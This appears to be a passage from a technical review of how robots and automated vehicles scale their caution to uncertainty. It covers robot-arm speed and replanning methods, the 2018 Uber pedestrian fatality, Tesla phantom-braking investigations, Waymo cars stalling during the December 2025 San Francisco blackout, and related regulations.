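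| System | Collisions | Interventions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravSUITE with CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |
| TravSUITE without CVaR | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Smaller network, not trained to fill gaps in the map | 1 | 4 | 4.33 m/s |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same network. With CVaR, the vehicle had no collisions but was 6 percent slower. In the main example, the vehicle encountered traffic cones, which were not in the training data. The planner chose a path through the cones without CVaR, but with CVaR the vehicle drove around them through the grass. Reducing the speed by 6 percent everywhere would not have changed the path, so the uncertainty estimate probably helped here. But a difference of two collisions on one short course could easily be due to chance.

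The abstract of *TravSUITE* reports 80 percent fewer navigation errors and 5 percent faster driving. These figures seem to come from a comparison with the smaller network, so they combine the benefits of filling gaps in the map and using CVaR.

The tests also leave two parts of the design unproven. On the real vehicle, Triest and colleagues based the speed limits on the average predicted speed instead of a quantile because conditions were difficult, so the limits did not become stricter where predictions were less certain. The risk setting also stayed at its most cautious value for most of the course, dropping to between 0.2 and 0.5 only in a few areas of denser vegetation. They didn't test a fixed setting of 0.8, which might have done just as well.

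## Robot arms that take smaller or fewer steps when unsure

Many robot arms run on policies that use the latest camera images to predict an action chunk, a short sequence of small movements. The arm carries out some or all of these movements before the policy receives new images and predicts again. An arm that carries out 12 movements at 30 per second moves for 0.4 seconds without visual correction.

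An unsure arm can make each movement smaller or carry out fewer movements before replanning. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that errors build up when an arm carries out many movements between images, while frequent replanning means running a large network more often. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, add that frequent replanning can make the arm jerk, because each new plan may differ from the last. If one plan passes a bottle on the left and the next passes it on the right, the arm may end up heading straight for it.

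### Changing the speed of a trained arm

*FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that changes an arm's speed without retraining its policy. A person requests a speed, such as double or half the original. At double speed, the software keeps every second movement in the chunk, and at half speed it splits each movement into two. It also multiplies each movement's length by a factor f, which depends on how sharply the planned path turns.

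For each pair of neighbouring movements, the software calculates 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The largest value in the chunk is its inconsistency, I. The factor is

f = f_c + (f_s − f_c)·e^(−50·I).

On a straight path, f equals f_s, and it approaches f_c as the turns get sharper. To speed the arm up, Hu and colleagues set f_s to 0.9 times the requested speed and f_c to 1. To slow it down, they set f_s to the requested speed and f_c to a value closer to 1. The last column of this table assumes an f_c of 0.8.

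| Sharpest turn in the chunk | f at double speed | f at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| 5° | 1.66 | 0.55 |
| 10° | 1.37 | 0.66 |
| 20° | 1.04 | 0.79 |

In both columns, inconsistency brings the movements back towards their original length, so a fast-moving arm takes smaller steps in a turn and a slow-moving arm takes larger ones.

This signal comes from the shape of a single chunk, so it is not an uncertainty estimate in the usual sense. A policy that is certain about a sharp corner also produces a high value. Hu and colleagues use it as a sign that the arm has reached a critical part of the task. People demonstrating a task tend to hesitate and make small corrections when they grasp or place an object, and the policy learns to do the same. In demonstrations of five simulated tasks, inconsistency peaked during grasping and placing.

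### When slowing down causes failures

Hu and colleagues tested the software on a real arm that put a peach on a plate, dropped a tennis ball into a can, stacked two cubes and poured almonds from one cup to another. At the original speed, the arm succeeded in 93.8 percent of trials. The table compares FreeSpeed with uniform retiming, which speeds up or slows down every part of the task equally. Each success rate comes from 80 trials, and the actual speeds are based only on successful trials.

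| Requested speed | Success, uniform | Actual speed, uniform | Success, FreeSpeed | Actual speed, FreeSpeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2× | 55.0% | 0.25× | 90.0% | 0.40× |
| 0.3× | 66.2% | 0.37× | 93.8% | 0.47× |
| 0.5× | 82.5% | 0.57× | 96.2% | 0.68× |
| 2× | 77.5% | 1.69× | 97.5% | 1.44× |
| 3× | 38.8% | 1.93× | 95.0% | 1.62× |
| 4× | 11.2% | 2.18× | 91.2% | 1.75× |

The uniformly slowed arm failed more often the slower it went, so smaller movements caused some of the failures that caution is supposed to prevent. In example runs, it released the tennis ball beside the can at half speed and failed to grasp the peach at a fifth of normal speed.

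FreeSpeed stayed closer to the original speed, which explains part of its advantage, but it also did better at similar actual speeds. It succeeded in 75 of 80 trials at 0.47 times normal speed, while uniform slowing succeeded in 66 at the slightly faster 0.57. It evidently matters where in the task the arm slows down.

The failures probably occur because a slow arm produces inputs unlike those in the policy's training data. On one simulated task at a requested speed of 0.3×, Hu and colleagues measured how far the policy's inputs were from the training data. Uniform slowing increased the typical distance by 68 percent compared with normal speed, while FreeSpeed increased it by 13 percent. This policy receives eight successive observations, which look almost identical when the arm moves very slowly. However, the latest observation alone showed a similar shift, so the lack of visible motion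 can't be the whole explanation.

Slowing down harms only some policies. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of chained instructions, the general-purpose policy π0.5 completed 62.5 percent of its chains at about a fifth of normal speed and 63.4 percent at normal speed. Before making an arm slow down when uncertain, an engineer should check that it can still do the task slowly.

Hu and colleagues also ran a version of the constant-caution baseline. On three simulated tasks at a requested speed of 2×, they replaced the varying factor with each of 11 fixed factors from 1.0 to 2.0. FreeSpeed succeeded in 95.3 percent of runs at an actual speed of 1.38×. Of the fixed factors that gave about the same speed, the most successful was 1.4, which succeeded in 92.0 percent of runs at 1.37×, or five fewer runs out of 150.

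Choosing the best fixed factor for each task removes most of this gap. When the arm had to shelve a book, a fixed factor of 1.4 gave the same 88 percent success as FreeSpeed at almost the same speed. In this test, the varying factor mainly saves people from searching for the right setting for each task. Hu and colleagues didn't run the same test for slowing down.

### Replanning sooner

Liang and colleagues instead vary how many movements the arm makes before replanning. Their software samples several chunks from the same images and measures the entropy of each future movement, which is high when the samples differ widely. It then averages the entropy over the first movement, the first two, the first three and so on, and cuts the chunk just before the largest jump in the average. If the entropies are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, the averages are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, so the arm makes four movements. A minimum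 length prevents very short chunks.

This rule depends on where the uncertainty rises, not on how high it is. If all five values were ten times as large, the arm would still carry out four movements. An arm that is equally unsure about every planned movement may therefore be no more careful than one that is equally sure about them all.

In 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the arm did worst when it replanned most often. It succeeded in 47.0 percent of runs when it always replanned after two movements, 61.2 percent after eight and 59.7 percent after sixteen. Varying the number of movements gave 62.0 percent, only 0.8 percentage points more than the best fixed number.

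Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, keep the cutting rule but replace the entropy with a measure that needs only one chunk. It works with policies trained by flow matching, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a chunk. Their method, DUAC, examines the chunk when the refinement is 90 percent complete. If the remaining steps would remove small changes to the unfinished chunk, the policy has settled on a movement and the uncertainty is low. For a movement described by D numbers, the measure is

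U = (0.01/0.9)·(D + 0.1·T),

where T adds up how strongly the refinement pushes each number back after a small change to it. If T is −10D, the refinement cancels the changes completely and U is zero. For a movement with seven numbers and a T of −35, U is about 0.04.

Ben-Ami and colleagues tested DUAC with π0.5 in the simulated kitchen tasks, with 2,400 runs for each method.

| How the arm decided when to replan | Average movements carried out | Success |
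|---|---|---|
| Always after 25 | 25.0 | 51.8% |
| Always after 50 | 50.0 | 49.8% |
| Entropy of sampled chunks | 26.8 | 47.1% |
| DUAC | 29.6 | 52.3% |

The first and third rows are close to a comparison at equal caution, because the arm replanned about equally often in both. It did worse when entropy decided the timing. DUAC did half a percentage point better than the fixed 25, a difference of only 13 runs, while replanning about 15 percent less often.

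They also moved objects away from their training positions in LIBERO-Pro, a harder version of the household benchmark LIBERO. The arm succeeded 47.2 percent of the time when it always replanned after ten movements, 48.7 percent with entropy and 49.2 percent with DUAC. But some of DUAC's gain may come from replanning more often, since the arm replanned after about eight movements on average with DUAC and they didn't test always replanning after eight.

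Producing a chunk took 68 milliseconds without an uncertainty estimate, 204 with DUAC and 583 with entropy, because the entropy method required 20 sampled chunks. On a real arm, the longer delays could cancel some of the benefit of replanning sooner. Two other methods avoid sampling by using the network's attention weights, which determine how much each input counts. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) treats these weights as a sign of confidence, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cuts the chunk where their entropy levels off.

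### Unsure, or free to choose

Entropy is a flawed signal for caution because it can be high when the policy has several good plans. In one simulated task, the arm has to put two moka pots on a stove and can start with either, so the sampled chunks differ widely even when the policy could carry out each plan well. Entropy rose sharply on this task, while DUAC's measure rose only a little. Both methods succeeded in 75 percent of runs, but the arm replanned 15 percent less often with DUAC.

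The spread among sampled actions includes both the differences between alternative paths and the variation around each path. Suppose an arm can pass 10 centimetres to the left or right of a box, and its path on either side varies by 1 centimetre. The total variance is 10² + 1² = 101, a standard deviation of about 10 centimetres. DUAC measures roughly the 1 centimetre around the chosen path, while entropy reflects the full 10 centimetres.

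Treating a choice between several valid plans as uncertainty can hurt performance if the arm keeps replanning and switching sides. When opening a double door, the arm succeeded in 62 percent of runs with DUAC and 36 percent with entropy. When opening a single door, it succeeded in 52 percent with DUAC and 50 percent with entropy. For closing doors, however, DUAC helped more with single doors than with double ones, so having several valid plans can't explain all the differences.

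A low value from DUAC doesn't prove that the chosen plan is right either, because a policy can settle firmly on a bad movement. Römer and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between several uncertainty measures and the failure rates of ten simulated tasks. For three large policies, the correlation was 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29 for entropy, but 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for disagreement between two separately trained copies of the policy. The third policy tended to succeed more often on tasks where its entropy was higher.

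High entropy can even be a reason to speed up. In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) reason that people perform delicate steps in much the same way each time but move objects through open air in many different ways. They train a policy on ordinary demonstrations and use it to estimate the entropy at each moment. They then speed up the high-entropy stretches more than the others and train a new policy on the faster demonstrations.

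On 11 simulated tasks, this raised the success rate of one type of policy from 77 to 82 percent and made the arm 2.1 times as fast. Making the original policy skip every second movement lowered success to 69 percent and made the arm only 1.7 times as fast. On a real robot that scanned bags on a conveyor belt, the new policy succeeded in 21 of 30 trials instead of 18 and took half as long. When the belt ran twice as fast, it succeeded in 16 trials instead of 2.

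A few results got slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to differences in the robot's dynamics between the two speeds. Some grippers couldn't keep up with the faster commands until the researchers changed the grippers' control settings. The comparison also doesn't include a policy trained on uniformly sped-up demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much using entropy helped.

*DemoSpeedup* and the entropy-based replanning rule respond to the same signal in opposite ways. *DemoSpeedup* measures it on the training demonstrations, where the policy has plenty of data and a wide spread mostly reflects the variety in what people did. The replanning rule measures it while the robot is working, when the scene may be unfamiliar and the same spread could come from a lack of data. These two causes call for different safe responses, but they can't be told apart from the spread alone.

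### Trying something else

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, respond to uncertainty with more variety. Their software works with policies that give a probability to every possible value of each part of a movement. Such policies usually pick the likeliest value, which can make an arm commit to a poor plan when others are almost as likely. Choi and colleagues vary the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random as it rises:

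temperature = T₀/(1 + e^(−u)).

T₀ is the highest temperature allowed. The uncertainty u is strongly negative when one value has nearly all the probability and positive when the probabilities are closer to even. The arm therefore picks the most likely action when the policy is confident and samples more widely when it isn't. When uncertainty rises above its recent average, the software also spreads the network's visual attention more evenly over the image, which may bring in a detail that had been given little weight.

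The table gives success rates on LIBERO. The middle column gives the better result from three sampling rules that used the same settings throughout.

| Policy | Always the likeliest action | Best fixed sampling rule | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% |
| π0-FAST | 91.2% | 88.1% | 93.0% |

Sampling widely helped π0-FAST when it was limited to moments of uncertainty, but did harm when used all the time. But SCALE also changes the visual attention, unlike the fixed rules. On the longest tasks with OpenVLA, varying the temperature alone raised success from 52.7 to 58.0 percent, compared with 55.2 percent for the best fixed rule. Changing the attention as well raised it to 63.3 percent. Choi and colleagues tuned their settings on these same tasks, which may favour their method there.

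On a real arm, SCALE raised OpenVLA's success rate from 36.1 to 55.6 percent with familiar objects and from 22.9 to 39.6 percent with new ones. In one illustrated run with π0-FAST, the arm hit a bowl when it always took the most likely action. With SCALE, it lifted the object higher and cleared the bowl. Choi and colleagues don't report how often each version hit something, and more random movements could also cause collisions, so this one run is weak evidence about safety.

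### Returning to familiar positions

Measuring uncertainty by distance from the training data avoids confusing doubt with a free choice between actions. Winter, Klüpfel and colleagues use this distance in *A context-adaptive policy framework for robust and reactive robotic manipulation* to steer an arm back towards movements people have demonstrated. Their policy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similar examples. Its variance v is near 0 close to the demonstrations and near 1 far from them, regardless of how much the demonstrated actions differ.

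The arm's velocity is a weighted average of three commands:

velocity = (1 − g)(1 − v)·imitate + (1 − g)·v·return + g·goal.

The first command imitates the demonstrations, the second moves the arm to where the variance v is lower, and the third moves it to the goal. The weight g rises towards 1 near the goal. Far from the goal, a variance of 0.2 gives imitation 80 percent of the weight, and a variance of 0.8 gives it 20 percent. The second command also gets faster as the variance grows, so it becomes about 16 times as strong when the variance rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The arm therefore changes direction gradually.

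Winter and colleagues tested the parts of this system on a real arm that grasped a ball and placed a soft silicone fish fillet on a tray. Each entry in the table comes from 20 trials.

| Commands used | Success, ball | Collisions, ball | Success, fish | Collisions, fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate | 0% | 16 | 0% | 7 |
| Imitate and return | 55% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Imitate and goal | 5% | 16 | 20% | 3 |
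| All three | 100% | 0 | 95% | 0 |

Adding the return command cut the collisions from 23 to none. This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that responding to uncertainty can prevent collisions on a real arm, although the researchers stopped the arm by hand when they expected a hard collision. The arm avoided collisions by changing direction, not by taking smaller steps. The researchers didn't test a return command with a constant weight, like those in earlier systems, so we can't tell how much the varying weight contributed.

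The imitation policy slows down on its own when it is uncertain, because its Gaussian process predicts velocities close to zero far from the training data. In 40 trials it collided 23 times and timed out 17 times. Diffusion Policy, a neural network without this property, collided 39 times and timed out once. The two policies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that slowing down turned some collisions into timeouts.

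The full system can also stall if two commands cancel out. Very far from the demonstrations, the variance is almost the same in every direction, so the return command has no useful direction.

The variance also misses errors that occur in familiar positions. In a third experiment, the arm grasped boxes, bottles and cans from a conveyor belt and had 11 collisions in 153 trials. Five came in the 18 trials at the fastest belt speed, 3 centimetres per second. Most failures happened because the gripper wasn't lined up with the object. A gripper that is a centimetre off target may still be close to a demonstrated position, so the variance stays low.

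None of these experiments tested whether smaller steps reduce the force of contact. Hu and colleagues ran their arm in a mode that makes it behave like a spring, so the force grows as the commanded position moves further into an obstacle. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, an arm commanded to a point 10 millimetres inside a table presses on it with 10 newtons. Ten steps of 1 millimetre end with the same force as one step of 10 millimetres, unless the arm detects the contact and stops partway. The gripper in that experiment had touch sensors in its fingertips, but neither the policy nor FreeSpeed used their readings.

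## Cars on public roads that braked too late or for nothing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, but the software made no plan to slow down for her until the last 0.2 seconds.

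This car's perception software relied on machine learning, but its planner followed rules written by engineers rather than a learned policy. The crash is still relevant to uncertainty-scaled caution because the perception software kept changing its classification of the woman, and the planner did not slow the car in response.

### The last 5.6 seconds

| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
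|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
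| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had lost a few miles per hour only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road. At a typical walking speed of 1.4 m/s, two positions one second apart would have shown her moving 1.4 metres sideways.

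The planner received only the current prediction, and until 1.5 seconds before impact every prediction placed her outside the car's path. None of the planner's rules counted how often the predictions changed. The car was also less careful around objects it could not identify, because the planner assumed they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the way.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner generated a path around the object. By 1.2 seconds, steering around it was no longer possible, and avoiding a collision would have required harder braking than the software allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for such emergencies because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while Uber expected the person in the driver's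 seat to take over. The car did not alert her when the delay began.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. This design fell back on a human operator who might not know that she had to act. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

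The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² of extra deceleration each second, which would have reduced the benefit of removing the delay alone. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking from that moment under this limit would have cut the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, and braking from the same moment under the new limit would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

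### What gentle braking would have done

A graded response could have started much earlier. The following calculation is illustrative. It uses the speeds and distances in the NTSB's report and the formula

impact speed = √(v² − 2ad),

where v is the speed when braking begins, a is the deceleration and d is the distance to the point of impact. It assumes that the brakes act at once.

| Deceleration | Braking from 5.6 s (107 m away) | Braking from 3.9 s (74 m away) |
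|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 30 mph | 36 mph |
| 1.5 m/s² | 19 mph | 30 mph |
| 2 m/s² | Stops 9 m short | 23 mph |
| 3 m/s² | Stops 41 m short | Stops 7 m short |

The last column is the fairer test, because at 5.6 seconds before impact the software had only just detected the woman and had not yet produced conflicting classifications. By 3.9 seconds it had changed its classification twice. Braking at 2 m/s² from that point, less than a third of the deceleration the software allowed, would have reduced the kinetic energy at impact to about 35 percent of its actual value.

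It would also have delayed the car by about a second. The woman was walking from the car's left to its right, and the damage was slightly right of centre, so the extra 1.4 metres she could have walked in that time might have taken her clear of the car. Volvo, which built the car, found the same effect in simulation. Its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 simulated variations of the woman's movement, this braking avoided the collision by giving her time to walk out of the way. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph.

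These figures don't show that slowing for unstable classifications would be a good rule in general. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB doesn't report how often their classifications changed around harmless objects. If they changed at every parked car, the rule would have made the cars drive slowly on every street with parked cars.

Uber responded mainly by improving the software's predictions. The revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and it can predict that a pedestrian will cross away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, this software recognised the woman from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, which prevented the collision. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe.

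When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it also lowered its cars' top speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, a constant form of caution that cuts kinetic energy at top speed by 69 percent. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but only at the lower speed, so its experience doesn't show whether a car at 45 mph could have done without the delay.

### Braking for nothing

Drivers call the error Uber was trying to avoid "phantom braking". On 16 February 2022, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into it in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y, an estimated 416,000 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) reports 354 complaints in nine months. Owners said that with driver assistance on, their cars had braked suddenly at motorway speeds, often several times in one drive. The agency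 listed no crashes or injuries.

By 4 May 2022, complaints had risen to 758, according to a letter to Tesla from NHTSA (2022). That is about one for every 550 cars in the original estimate, although many owners never report a fault, and publicity can prompt others to report one.

In a second letter, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA defines the alleged defect as braking when there is no imminent danger of a collision. It asks Tesla for details of 148 recorded clips identified as false-positive slowdowns, including how hard and how long each car braked and its speed before and after.

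The speed lost matters because of the driver behind. Suppose that driver copies the braking exactly, but only after a reaction time t. The gap between the cars then shrinks by

speed lost × t.

If the car in front slows from 30 to 24 m/s and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 9 metres. If the car in front brakes to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 45 metres. A driver following one second behind at 30 m/s has a gap of 30 metres, so the first case is safe and the second ends in a collision unless the driver brakes harder than the car in front. Lütjens and colleagues object that slowing is not always safe, and this applies much more strongly to sudden stops than to small reductions in speed. A false alarm is therefore less dangerous to the driver behind if it triggers a graded response rather than an emergency stop.

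NHTSA closed the investigation, which by then covered 695,000 vehicles, on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, as reported in Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). According to a Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), the agency also noted that the reported slowdowns had not moved the cars sideways in their lanes or closed the gap to following vehicles enough to cause a collision. Tesla had released a software update for the problem in early 2022. Reports fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the closure.

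The 300 figure is lower than the 354 in the agency's opening document, so the two counts may use different definitions. The fall is large either way, but complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake, because owners may have stopped reporting a problem they had grown used to. It is also unclear from the agency's letters whether any estimate of uncertainty triggered the braking. The Tesla case therefore shows the problems false alarms can cause, but not how a system that scales its caution to uncertainty would perform.

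There is some evidence that other drivers run into automated cars from behind, but little about why. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the test car from behind in 25 of them and sideswiped it in eight others. The list doesn't show in how many of the 25 the test car had slowed unexpectedly and in how many it was waiting at a red light. It also gives no comparable figure for cars with human drivers on the same roads. The pattern is consistent with the cars braking more often or more abruptly than other drivers anticipated, but it is weak evidence that they did.

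### When a whole fleet hesitates

A single car that waits too long at a junction delays the few vehicles behind it. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and hundreds of cars with the same software encountered the same problem at once.

Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request confirmation from a remote worker that it can proceed. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but a sharp rise in requests created a backlog. Some cars stood still while waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion.

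Waymo (2026) gives a more detailed timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Lights began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

A modest increase in requests can cause long delays. Suppose the remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 12 arrive, the queue grows by 2 a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front. Each car follows the same rule in both cases, but the safety check fails when the cars all become uncertain together rather than at different times.

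Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so it overstates how often cars got stuck at dark lights. According to a summary of a later city hearing by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

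*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation where the power cut began. One bus was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The agency believes these records miss many incidents, because staff had more urgent work than documenting them.

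*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 2 March 2026, a city supervisor pointed to video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the stalled robotaxis. Some robotaxis had also blocked one another. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each one as independent.

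Waiting for a remote worker is a fallback switch. A graded alternative would be for the car to creep into the junction, going slower the less certain it is that the way is clear. This would avoid the queue but could put the car in the path of crossing traffic. Waymo doesn't report how often remote workers told cars not to proceed, so it isn't clear how many dangerous crossings the checks prevented.

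Waymo says that it introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small. After the power cut, it made two main changes. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars an explanation for the dark lights, so they are less uncertain and send fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark lights rise suddenly, a sign of growing uncertainty across the fleet, so that they can act sooner. Neither Waymo statement includes results from a later blackout of similar size.

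### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, which sets international requirements for automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, ties a car's maximum speed to how far ahead its sensors can detect. Under the version that allows speeds up to 130 km/h, the sensors must reach at least 60 metres for a maximum of 80 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. A car needs about these distances to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s². Because sensors can't always reach their full range, the regulation also requires the system to compensate, for example by driving more slowly in bad weather.

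This makes speed depend on how far the car can detect objects, but not on how well it can identify them or predict their movements. The Tempe car was travelling at about 71 km/h. At that speed, the regulation would require a range of about 51 metres, and the car detected the woman at twice that distance. The regulation doesn't apply to a city street like the one in Tempe, but the comparison shows that a car can have enough sensor range for its speed and still fail to brake.

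California's Public Utilities Commission measures excessive caution by requiring companies to report "stoppage events". A 2024 decision defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which an automated vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that the definition is hard to apply because only an expert review can show whether a car needed help.

The commission began work on new rules for robotaxi services in August 2025. In February 2026, the SFMTA asked it to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows, joint exercises with city agencies, and disclosure of where stoppages happen and how long they last. Waymo had told the commission two weeks earlier that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address.
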